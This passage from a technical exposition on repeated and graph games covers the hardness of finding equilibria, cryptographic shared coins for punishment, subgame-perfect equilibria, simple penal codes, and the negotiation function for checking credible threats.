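An equilibrium need not use the worst possible punishment, so the hardness of minmax does not by itself make equilibria hard to find. Borgs and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which adds a third player, the kibitzer, to any two-player game. The kibitzer suggests another action for one of the two original players. That player pays the kibitzer the difference if the suggested action would have earned more, and the kibitzer pays the player the difference if it would have earned less. All other payoffs are 0.

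Each of the three players can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 when the others randomise independently, and the payoffs always add up to 0. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 0 in every equilibrium of the repeated game. If the two original players ever failed to play an equilibrium of their own game, the kibitzer could suggest a profitable switch and earn more than 0. Nobody could punish the kibitzer for this later, since it can always guarantee 0. Any equilibrium of the repeated three-player game thus contains an equilibrium of the original two-player game.

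Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is therefore PPAD-complete under randomised reductions. The result holds for payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, for errors that shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, and for discount factors whose distance from 1 shrinks at such a rate. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still gives the hardness of minmax as the reason Littman and Stone's method does not extend to more than two players.

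### A secret coin made with encryption

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute the conclusion that equilibria of repeated games are hard to find. Borgs and colleagues let a deviator use any strategy, however hard it is to compute, and their players cannot remember the results of earlier coin tosses. Halpern and colleagues limit everyone, including deviators, to polynomial-time computation and give the players memory. The punishers can then create a secret shared coin during the game, with no means of communication except their actions:

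1. **Agree on a path.** The players repeat a fixed sequence of joint actions until player j deviates.
2. **Share a secret.** Each punisher generates a public and a private key and broadcasts the public one. To send bits, a player sorts the available actions into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. One punisher then picks a random number, the seed, and sends it to each of the others under that player's public key. Player j sees all the messages but cannot decrypt them.
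3. **Punish.** In every later round, the punishers feed the seed and the number of the round into a pseudorandom function, whose results no polynomial-time player can tell from random ones without the seed. They use the result as a shared coin and play the worst correlated punishment, which they have found by linear programming.

Player j can earn a lot during the second step, because the punishers are busy sending messages. The length of this step is polynomial in the size of the game, so this gain becomes negligible if the players are patient enough.

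For a fixed number of players and a fixed range of whole-number payoffs, the algorithm finds such strategies in polynomial time. For any polynomial q chosen in advance, no polynomial-time deviator can gain more than 1/q(n) if the game is large enough and the players are patient enough. Both results assume that secure public-key encryption exists.

In the kibitzer game, a shared coin lets the two original players punish the kibitzer. Suppose that each of them earns 1 if they pick the same bit and 0 otherwise. If they randomise independently, they cannot push the kibitzer's average payoff below 0. If they secretly share a fair coin and both pick its result, they always match, and any bit the kibitzer suggests is wrong half the time. The kibitzer then loses 1/2 per round on average.

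### Why fixed choices avoid the problem

Punishers on a graph with GR(1) goals use deterministic strategies, so each can play its part of the joint plan alone, without encryption or a shared coin. Minmax is hard to compute because it requires searching for separate probabilities for each punisher. Computing Force(X) avoids this search, because a program only has to check the joint actions in the transition table.

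Fixed bits are a weaker threat than a shared coin, as in matching pennies. If a payoff of 1 in the bit game leads to *good* and a payoff of 0 to *dead*, J can beat any fixed bits, whereas a shared coin would make J lose half the time. A deterministic pseudorandom sequence would not help A and B either, because J has unlimited computing power in this model and knows their machines. Halpern and colleagues' method works only because the deviator's computing power is limited and the punishers toss real coins to create their keys and the seed.

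If players on a graph can randomise, the search for equilibria can become undecidable. According to Bouyer and colleagues, Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved this for games with chance moves, and a similar result for randomised equilibria in games without them. Brice adds that with chance moves, the constrained existence problem is undecidable when players maximise their expected payoffs, even if they receive rewards only at terminal states. If all players instead care only about the worst possible outcome, the problem is NP-complete.

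Taking turns removes the need to randomise on graphs without chance moves, and it also helps in repeated games. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Mansour and colleagues, 2010) gives an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium of a repeated game in which any number of players act at alternating times. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. For three or more players who move simultaneously, no such algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time solution.

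## Whether punishers would carry out the threat

In the definition of a punishing state, the coalition against j aims only to make j's goal fail. But actual punishers have their own goals, and carrying out a punishment can make those goals fail.

Consider a game with two decisions. In state a, player J moves to l or to b. In b, player K moves to x or to y. The play then stays forever in whichever of l, x and y it has reached, with these results:

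| Final state | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| **l** | loses | wins |
| **x** | loses | loses |
| **y** | wins | wins |

State b is punishing for J, because K can move to x, where J loses. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for J to go to l while K plans to answer b with x, since J loses either way and K already wins at l. But if J did go to b, the threat would have failed, and K would choose y, where K wins, over x, where K loses. If J foresees this, J goes to b and wins.

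Game theorists call K's plan a non-credible threat. Brice gives an everyday example in which cars enter and leave a car park through a gap wide enough for one. The drivers take turns, and if anyone jumps the queue, all the others stop driving for good. Nobody gains by jumping the queue, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but drivers who want to get home would not carry out the threat.

### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

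Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium in 1965, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. A combination of strategies is subgame-perfect if, after every history the rules allow, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. This includes histories that occur only if somebody deviates.

In the example, K's plan to answer b with x fails this test because K gains by switching to y after the history a, b. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, J goes to b and K chooses y.

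Punishers would carry out many threats. In the six-state game, for example, J loses under the agreement on c p c q. K can punish J's detour through d just by continuing to visit p and q in turn, which also achieves K's own goal, GF p. From e and r, where K is powerless, J settles in r and wins. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium after every history.

K could also spare J by always going to p, and K's payoff would be no lower. Subgame perfection only requires that a punisher cannot do better by relenting. When payoffs are 0 and 1, punishers are often indifferent, since a player who will win or lose regardless can carry out any threat.

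### Punishments that end

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is subgame-perfect because permanent defection is an equilibrium. Minmax punishments can be less credible. In Aumann's game, where Rowena chooses an even division (10 each) or a greedy one (100 for her, 1 for Colin), Colin gives up 1 in every round he punishes greed.

In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, solved this problem for long-run averages by letting the punishment end. Suppose Colin punishes each greedy offer for nine rounds, after which both return to the even division. If Rowena is greedy at every opportunity, she earns 100 in one round out of every ten and nothing in the other nine, so she still averages 10. Colin's loss lasts only nine rounds and does not change his long-run average, so he does not mind punishing.

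In general, let u be a player's average under the agreement, M the most the player can earn in one round, and v the minmax value. Then T rounds of punishment are enough if M + T·v ≤ (T + 1)·u, or

T ≥ (M − u)/(u − v).

The same rule applies to punishers who shirk. If u equals v, no fixed length is enough, and each punishment must last longer than the one before. With this adjustment, every feasible and individually rational list of payoffs can be achieved in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For players who care only about long-run averages, requiring threats to be credible therefore removes none of the payoffs that the Nash folk theorem allows.

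This relies on the punishers' indifference to finite losses. Under Rubinstein's overtaking criterion, finite losses matter, so a punisher who shirks must be punished in turn, possibly for longer than the punishment they avoided. Under discounting, this chain of ever longer punishments can fail, because the punishers lose more by carrying out a long enough punishment than they could lose from any later one.

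### Rewarding those who punish

Fudenberg and Maskin proved a subgame-perfect folk theorem for players who discount future payoffs. With two players, the solution is for both to suffer during the punishment and to start it again if either of them departs from it. In Aumann's game, any deviation leads to T rounds in which Rowena is greedy and Colin punishes, so both earn 0. Then they return to the even division. Two conditions have to hold:

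- **Rowena does not start.** Greed earns her 100 once, then nothing for T rounds, then 10 per round. This does not pay if 1 + δ + … + δᵀ ≥ 10.
- **Colin does not stop early.** At the start of the punishment, going through with it is worth 10·δᵀ to him. If he accepts the greedy division instead, he earns 1 at once but the T rounds start again. This does not pay if δᵀ ≥ 0.1.

If the discount factor δ is 0.93, the first condition requires at least 16 rounds of punishment and the second allows at most 31. Permanent punishment would violate the second condition for any δ below 1.

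With three or more players, there may be no joint action that holds everybody to their minmax value at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a reward. After the others have held player j to the minmax value for T rounds, the players move to a new agreement that gives each punisher a small bonus over the old one and gives j none. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus. Suppose punishing lowers a punisher's payoff by 10 per round for 20 rounds and the bonus is 0.1 per round forever after. With discount factor δ, the bonus makes up for the loss if 0.1·δ²⁰ ≥ 10·(1 − δ²⁰), which requires δ to be at least about 0.9995. If the punishers have to randomise, nobody can see whether they use the right probabilities, so the later rewards also have to make them indifferent between the actions they mix.

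The reward works only if the players can raise the punishers' payoffs without raising j's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. In their counterexample, which fails this condition, three players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if all three choices agree and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax value is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are.

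To see why, let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first round, each player chooses either A or B with probability at least 1/2, so at least two of them lean towards the same letter. If the third player picks that letter, all three choices agree with probability at least 1/4. What follows is again a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it is worth at least w. Therefore

w ≥ (1 − δ)·1/4 + δw, and so w ≥ 1/4.

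The players all receive the same payoff, so any reward for punishing the third player would also reward that player. In 1994, Dilip Abreu, Prajit Dutta and Lones Smith showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players rank all outcomes the same way.

### Simple penal codes

Abreu had already simplified the search for credible punishments in 1988. A simple penal code consists of one path of play for the agreement and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a single player i departs from the current path, even if it is i's own punishment path, the players start i's punishment path from the beginning. The punishment depends only on who deviated last, not on how serious the deviation was.

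The arrangement between Rowena and Colin is such a code, with the same punishment path for both. A code for n players has only n + 1 paths. To check it, we only need to compare the payoff from continuing with the payoff from deviating for one round, at each point of each path.

Abreu proved that any play produced by a deterministic subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be produced by one that uses a simple penal code, in which each player's punishment path follows the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium for that player. This works because a deviation deterred by some credible continuation is also deterred by the credible continuation that is worst for the deviator.

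The check of single departures relies on discounting, which makes distant rounds matter very little. It fails for goals such as GF w, which requires visiting w infinitely often. Suppose a player in state u can either stay there or go to w and return. Always staying in u loses, and so does making any finite number of trips to w, but making infinitely many trips wins.

### Subgame perfection on graphs

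Ummels proved in 2006 that turn-based games with ω-regular goals always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, according to *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022). This fails with simultaneous moves, since matching pennies does not even have a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

Average payoffs are different even when players take turns. Nash equilibria always exist, but subgame-perfect ones may not. In the standard counterexample, player 1 moves in state s₁ and player 2 in state s₂. Each can either stop the game or pass it to the other. A version with the following long-run averages shows the difficulty:

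| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 2 stops** | 2 | 2 |
| **Nobody ever stops** | 0 | 3 |

If the game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium, somebody would eventually have to stop after every history, because otherwise player 1 would get 0 but could get 1 by stopping.

Player 1 can never be the one to stop, because one of the players would then gain by deviating. Suppose player 1 planned to stop after some history but passed instead. If player 2 were the next to stop, player 1 would get 2, so passing would be better than stopping. If player 1 were the next to stop, player 2 would get 1 but could have had 2 by stopping just before.

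But if player 1 never stops, player 2 can pass forever and get 3. So nobody stops, which contradicts the first step.

*Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) reduces such counterexamples to a pattern in the players' preferences. One player ranks three outcomes z < y < x, and another ranks them x < z < y. Here x means that nobody stops, y that player 2 stops, and z that player 1 stops. With payoffs of 0 and 1, no player can rank three outcomes strictly, so the pattern cannot occur. The paper also cites a theorem that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists whenever the pattern is absent, but it covers only a restricted class of games and so does not imply Ummels's theorem.

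Relaxing the definition is one way to restore existence. In a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain after any history by changing finitely many choices. Brice (2026) notes in *The Weak Negotiation Function* that every prefix-independent game has one. In the stopping game, one such equilibrium has player 2 always stop and player 1 always pass. Player 2 could gain only by passing forever, which takes infinitely many changes, so the equilibrium is stable only if player 2 overlooks this most obvious deviation.

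Another relaxation ignores gains up to some small ε. The same paper mentions a conjecture that every average-payoff game has such an approximate equilibrium if players may randomise. For prefix-independent payoffs in general, *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) gives a two-player game with two states that has no such equilibrium when ε is small.

### Credible threats without a fixed length

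Even when subgame-perfect equilibria exist, finite machines may not be able to run them. An example from Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard has two states, a and b. Player 1 moves in a and player 2 moves in b. A player who stays in the current state earns 0 in that round, while the other earns 1. Moving to the other state earns both players 2.

If the players agree to repeat *a a a b b b*, each earns 6 every six rounds, an average of 1 per round. Player 1 could earn more by leaving *a* immediately. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1 by staying in *b* forever, but would then earn 0, so the threat is not credible.

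A temporary punishment is credible, because player 2 later returns to the agreed play and still averages 1. But no fixed length is enough to deter player 1. If player 2 stays in b for n rounds after each deviation, a player 1 who always deviates earns n + 4 in every n + 2 rounds, an average above 1. Player 2 has to stay longer each time, for example for the square of the number of rounds played so far. Player 1's average then falls to 1 in the limit. This is the repeated-game case in which u equals v, and it rules out finite-memory strategies.

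### The negotiation function

To find out which plays are outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria, we need to know how much a deviator can secure when the punishers also act in their own interest. What the punishers can accept depends in turn on what they could secure by deviating from the punishment. For turn-based games, Brice and colleagues resolve this circularity by computing these values step by step.

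A requirement λ gives every state s a number λ(s), the lowest payoff that the player who moves in s will accept from a play that visits s. A play is λ-consistent if each player's payoff is at least λ(s) for every state s on the play where that player moves. The punishers' joint strategy is λ-rational if, after every history that can arise under it, the deviator can still respond in a way that produces a λ-consistent play. The punishers may thus expect the deviator to return to the plan, but the resulting play must then be acceptable to every player.

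For a state s of player i, the negotiation function then gives the new requirement

nego(λ)(s) = min over λ-rational σ₋ᵢ of ( max over σᵢ of payᵢ(π((σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ), s)) ).

If no λ-rational punishment exists, the new requirement is infinite, and no play can meet it.

The computation starts with λ₀, which imposes no requirements. Every punishment is then rational, so λ₁ = nego(λ₀) contains the ordinary punishment values, and the λ₁-consistent plays are the outcomes of Nash equilibria. Applying nego repeatedly gives λ₂, λ₃ and so on, with requirements that never decrease. λ* is the lowest requirement that nego leaves unchanged. If the payoffs are prefix-independent and a worst rational punishment always exists, the λ*-consistent plays are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria. Both conditions hold for parity goals and average payoffs.

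In the game at the start of this section, the three final states involve no choice, so only a and b matter:

| Requirement | a (J moves) | b (K moves) | Consistent plays from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ₀** | none | none | a l, a b x, a b y |
| **λ₁** | 0 | 1 | a l, a b y |
| **λ₂** | 1 | 1 | a b y |
| **λ₃** | 1 | 1 | a b y |

In the step to λ₁, K may still move from b to x, so J cannot secure a win from a. K can secure a win from b by going to y. In the step to λ₂, K can no longer choose x because of its requirement of 1, so J can secure a win by going to b. The next step changes nothing. The play that stops at l is a Nash equilibrium outcome but not a subgame-perfect one.

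The same computation detects that the stopping game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium:

| Requirement | s₁ | s₂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ₁** | 1 | 2 | Each player can stop. |
| **λ₂** | 2 | 2 | Player 2 has to stop eventually, so player 1 can wait for 2. |
| **λ₃** | 2 | 3 | Player 1 will no longer stop for 1, so player 2 can pass forever. |
| **λ₄** | ∞ | ∞ | Player 2 demands 3, which leaves player 1 with 0. |

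For parity goals in a game with n states, the requirements stop changing at most n steps after λ₁. An equilibrium always exists, so every requirement from λ₁ on is 0 or 1, and each later step that changes anything raises the requirement of at least one state from 0 to 1.

For average payoffs, repeatedly applying the function may keep changing the requirement forever. Brice describes a game in which the requirement of two states runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Each value is 1 plus half of the one before, so the sequence approaches 2 but never reaches it. An algorithm therefore cannot rely on repeating the function until the requirement stops changing, but it can guess a requirement and check that the function leaves it unchanged.

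### Checking a punishment by negotiation

Brice checks this with a game between two players, Prover and Challenger, that starts from a state s of player i. Prover proposes a λ-consistent play from s. Challenger, on behalf of i, can accept it or deviate from it in one of i's states. After a deviation, Prover has to propose a new λ-consistent play from the state Challenger reached. Challenger wants i's payoff to be high and Prover wants it to be low. If both play well, i's payoff is nego(λ)(s).

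In the example with λ₁, Prover may propose that J go from a to l. If Challenger deviates to b, Prover would prefer to propose x, but that play is not consistent, so Prover has to propose y, and J wins.

Prover can choose from infinitely many plays, but in a parity game on a graph with n states, it needs only those that begin with at most n³ + n² states and then repeat a loop of at most n² states. It can also always propose the same play from the same state, so a list of these proposals is short evidence that a requirement is stable. For average payoffs, Prover may need infinite memory, but its successive proposals differ only in how often they repeat one particular loop, so a short description is still enough.

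### What subgame perfection costs

The constrained existence problem asks whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. Brice proves that this problem is NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria, with either parity goals or average payoffs, and for Nash equilibria with average payoffs. For subgame-perfect equilibria with parity goals, researchers previously knew only that the problem was NP-hard and could be solved in exponential time. In a later paper, Brice shows that it is also NP-complete for weak subgame-perfect equilibria with average payoffs.

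*On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* (2021) shows that deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium in a parity game satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, the same class as E-Nash with GR(1) goals. The constrained existence problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the number of players and the number of different parity numbers. GR(1) goals need only three parity numbers once the states contain the counters, and the resulting larger graph has polynomial size for a fixed number of players. For any fixed number of players, it therefore takes polynomial time to decide whether a turn-based game with GR(1) goals has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with given winners and losers.

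Two other questions arise when the strategies come from programs. The checking problem asks whether given machines for all the players form an equilibrium. In rational verification, as Brice and colleagues define it, only one player, Leader, follows a given machine, and the question is whether Leader's goal holds in every equilibrium among the other players. Their results for fixed machines are:

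| Goals | Checking, both kinds of equilibrium | Rational verification, Nash | Rational verification, subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity** | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| **Reach a target as soon as possible** | polynomial time | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| **Average payoffs** | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Subgame perfection thus makes rational verification harder only for reachability goals. The extra difficulty arises partly because the rest of a reachability game depends on which players have already reached their targets, and N players give 2ᴺ combinations. For a Nash equilibrium, only the deviator's progress matters once punishment begins.

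Average payoffs raise a different problem, because the other players may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Leader's machine steers them into something like the stopping game, it passes the test because there is no equilibrium in which Leader's goal fails. Brice and colleagues therefore require Leader's goal to hold whenever the others come as close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium as the game allows. This version is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when allowed to query an NP solver.

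The constrained existence problem is undecidable for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria when a player has to keep a stock of energy from ever falling below zero.

### Programs that cannot change their minds

The case for plain Nash punishment is strongest when the players are programs. If K's machine is programmed to go from b to x, it will do so whether or not this suits K. Its designer might object to the move, but chose it before the game began.

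Such a commitment can be valuable. If Colin could hand his decisions to a program that punishes greed forever, and Rowena knew it, a patient Rowena would offer the even division, and Colin would earn 10 per round instead of 1. This works only if Rowena knows the program and Colin cannot replace it. In practice, operators do replace programs. If a railway controller were programmed to deny every request forever after one faulty signal from a train, an operator would soon lose patience and restart it, ending the punishment.

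Commitment also does not explain every Nash equilibrium. In the game at the start of this section, K wins at both l and y, so K's designer gains nothing by building in the threat to go to x.

A weakness of subgame perfection is that punishers must assume a player who has just broken the agreement will keep to it from then on. Under the nine-round rule, punishing Rowena does not lower Colin's long-run average if she then returns to the even division. If she is greedy again after every punishment, Colin earns 1 in one round out of ten and averages 0.1, whereas he would average 1 by always accepting. The equilibrium condition does not account for this loss, because Rowena gains nothing by persisting either.

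The choice between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria also depends on what the designer wants to know. For a guarantee against every stable behaviour, Nash equilibria are safer, because they include all subgame-perfect equilibria as well as those that rest on threats the punishers would not carry out. A designer who wants to know whether the system can settle into some good behaviour should prefer subgame-perfect equilibria, because a Nash equilibrium may break down once a player deviates and the punishers do not carry out their threat.
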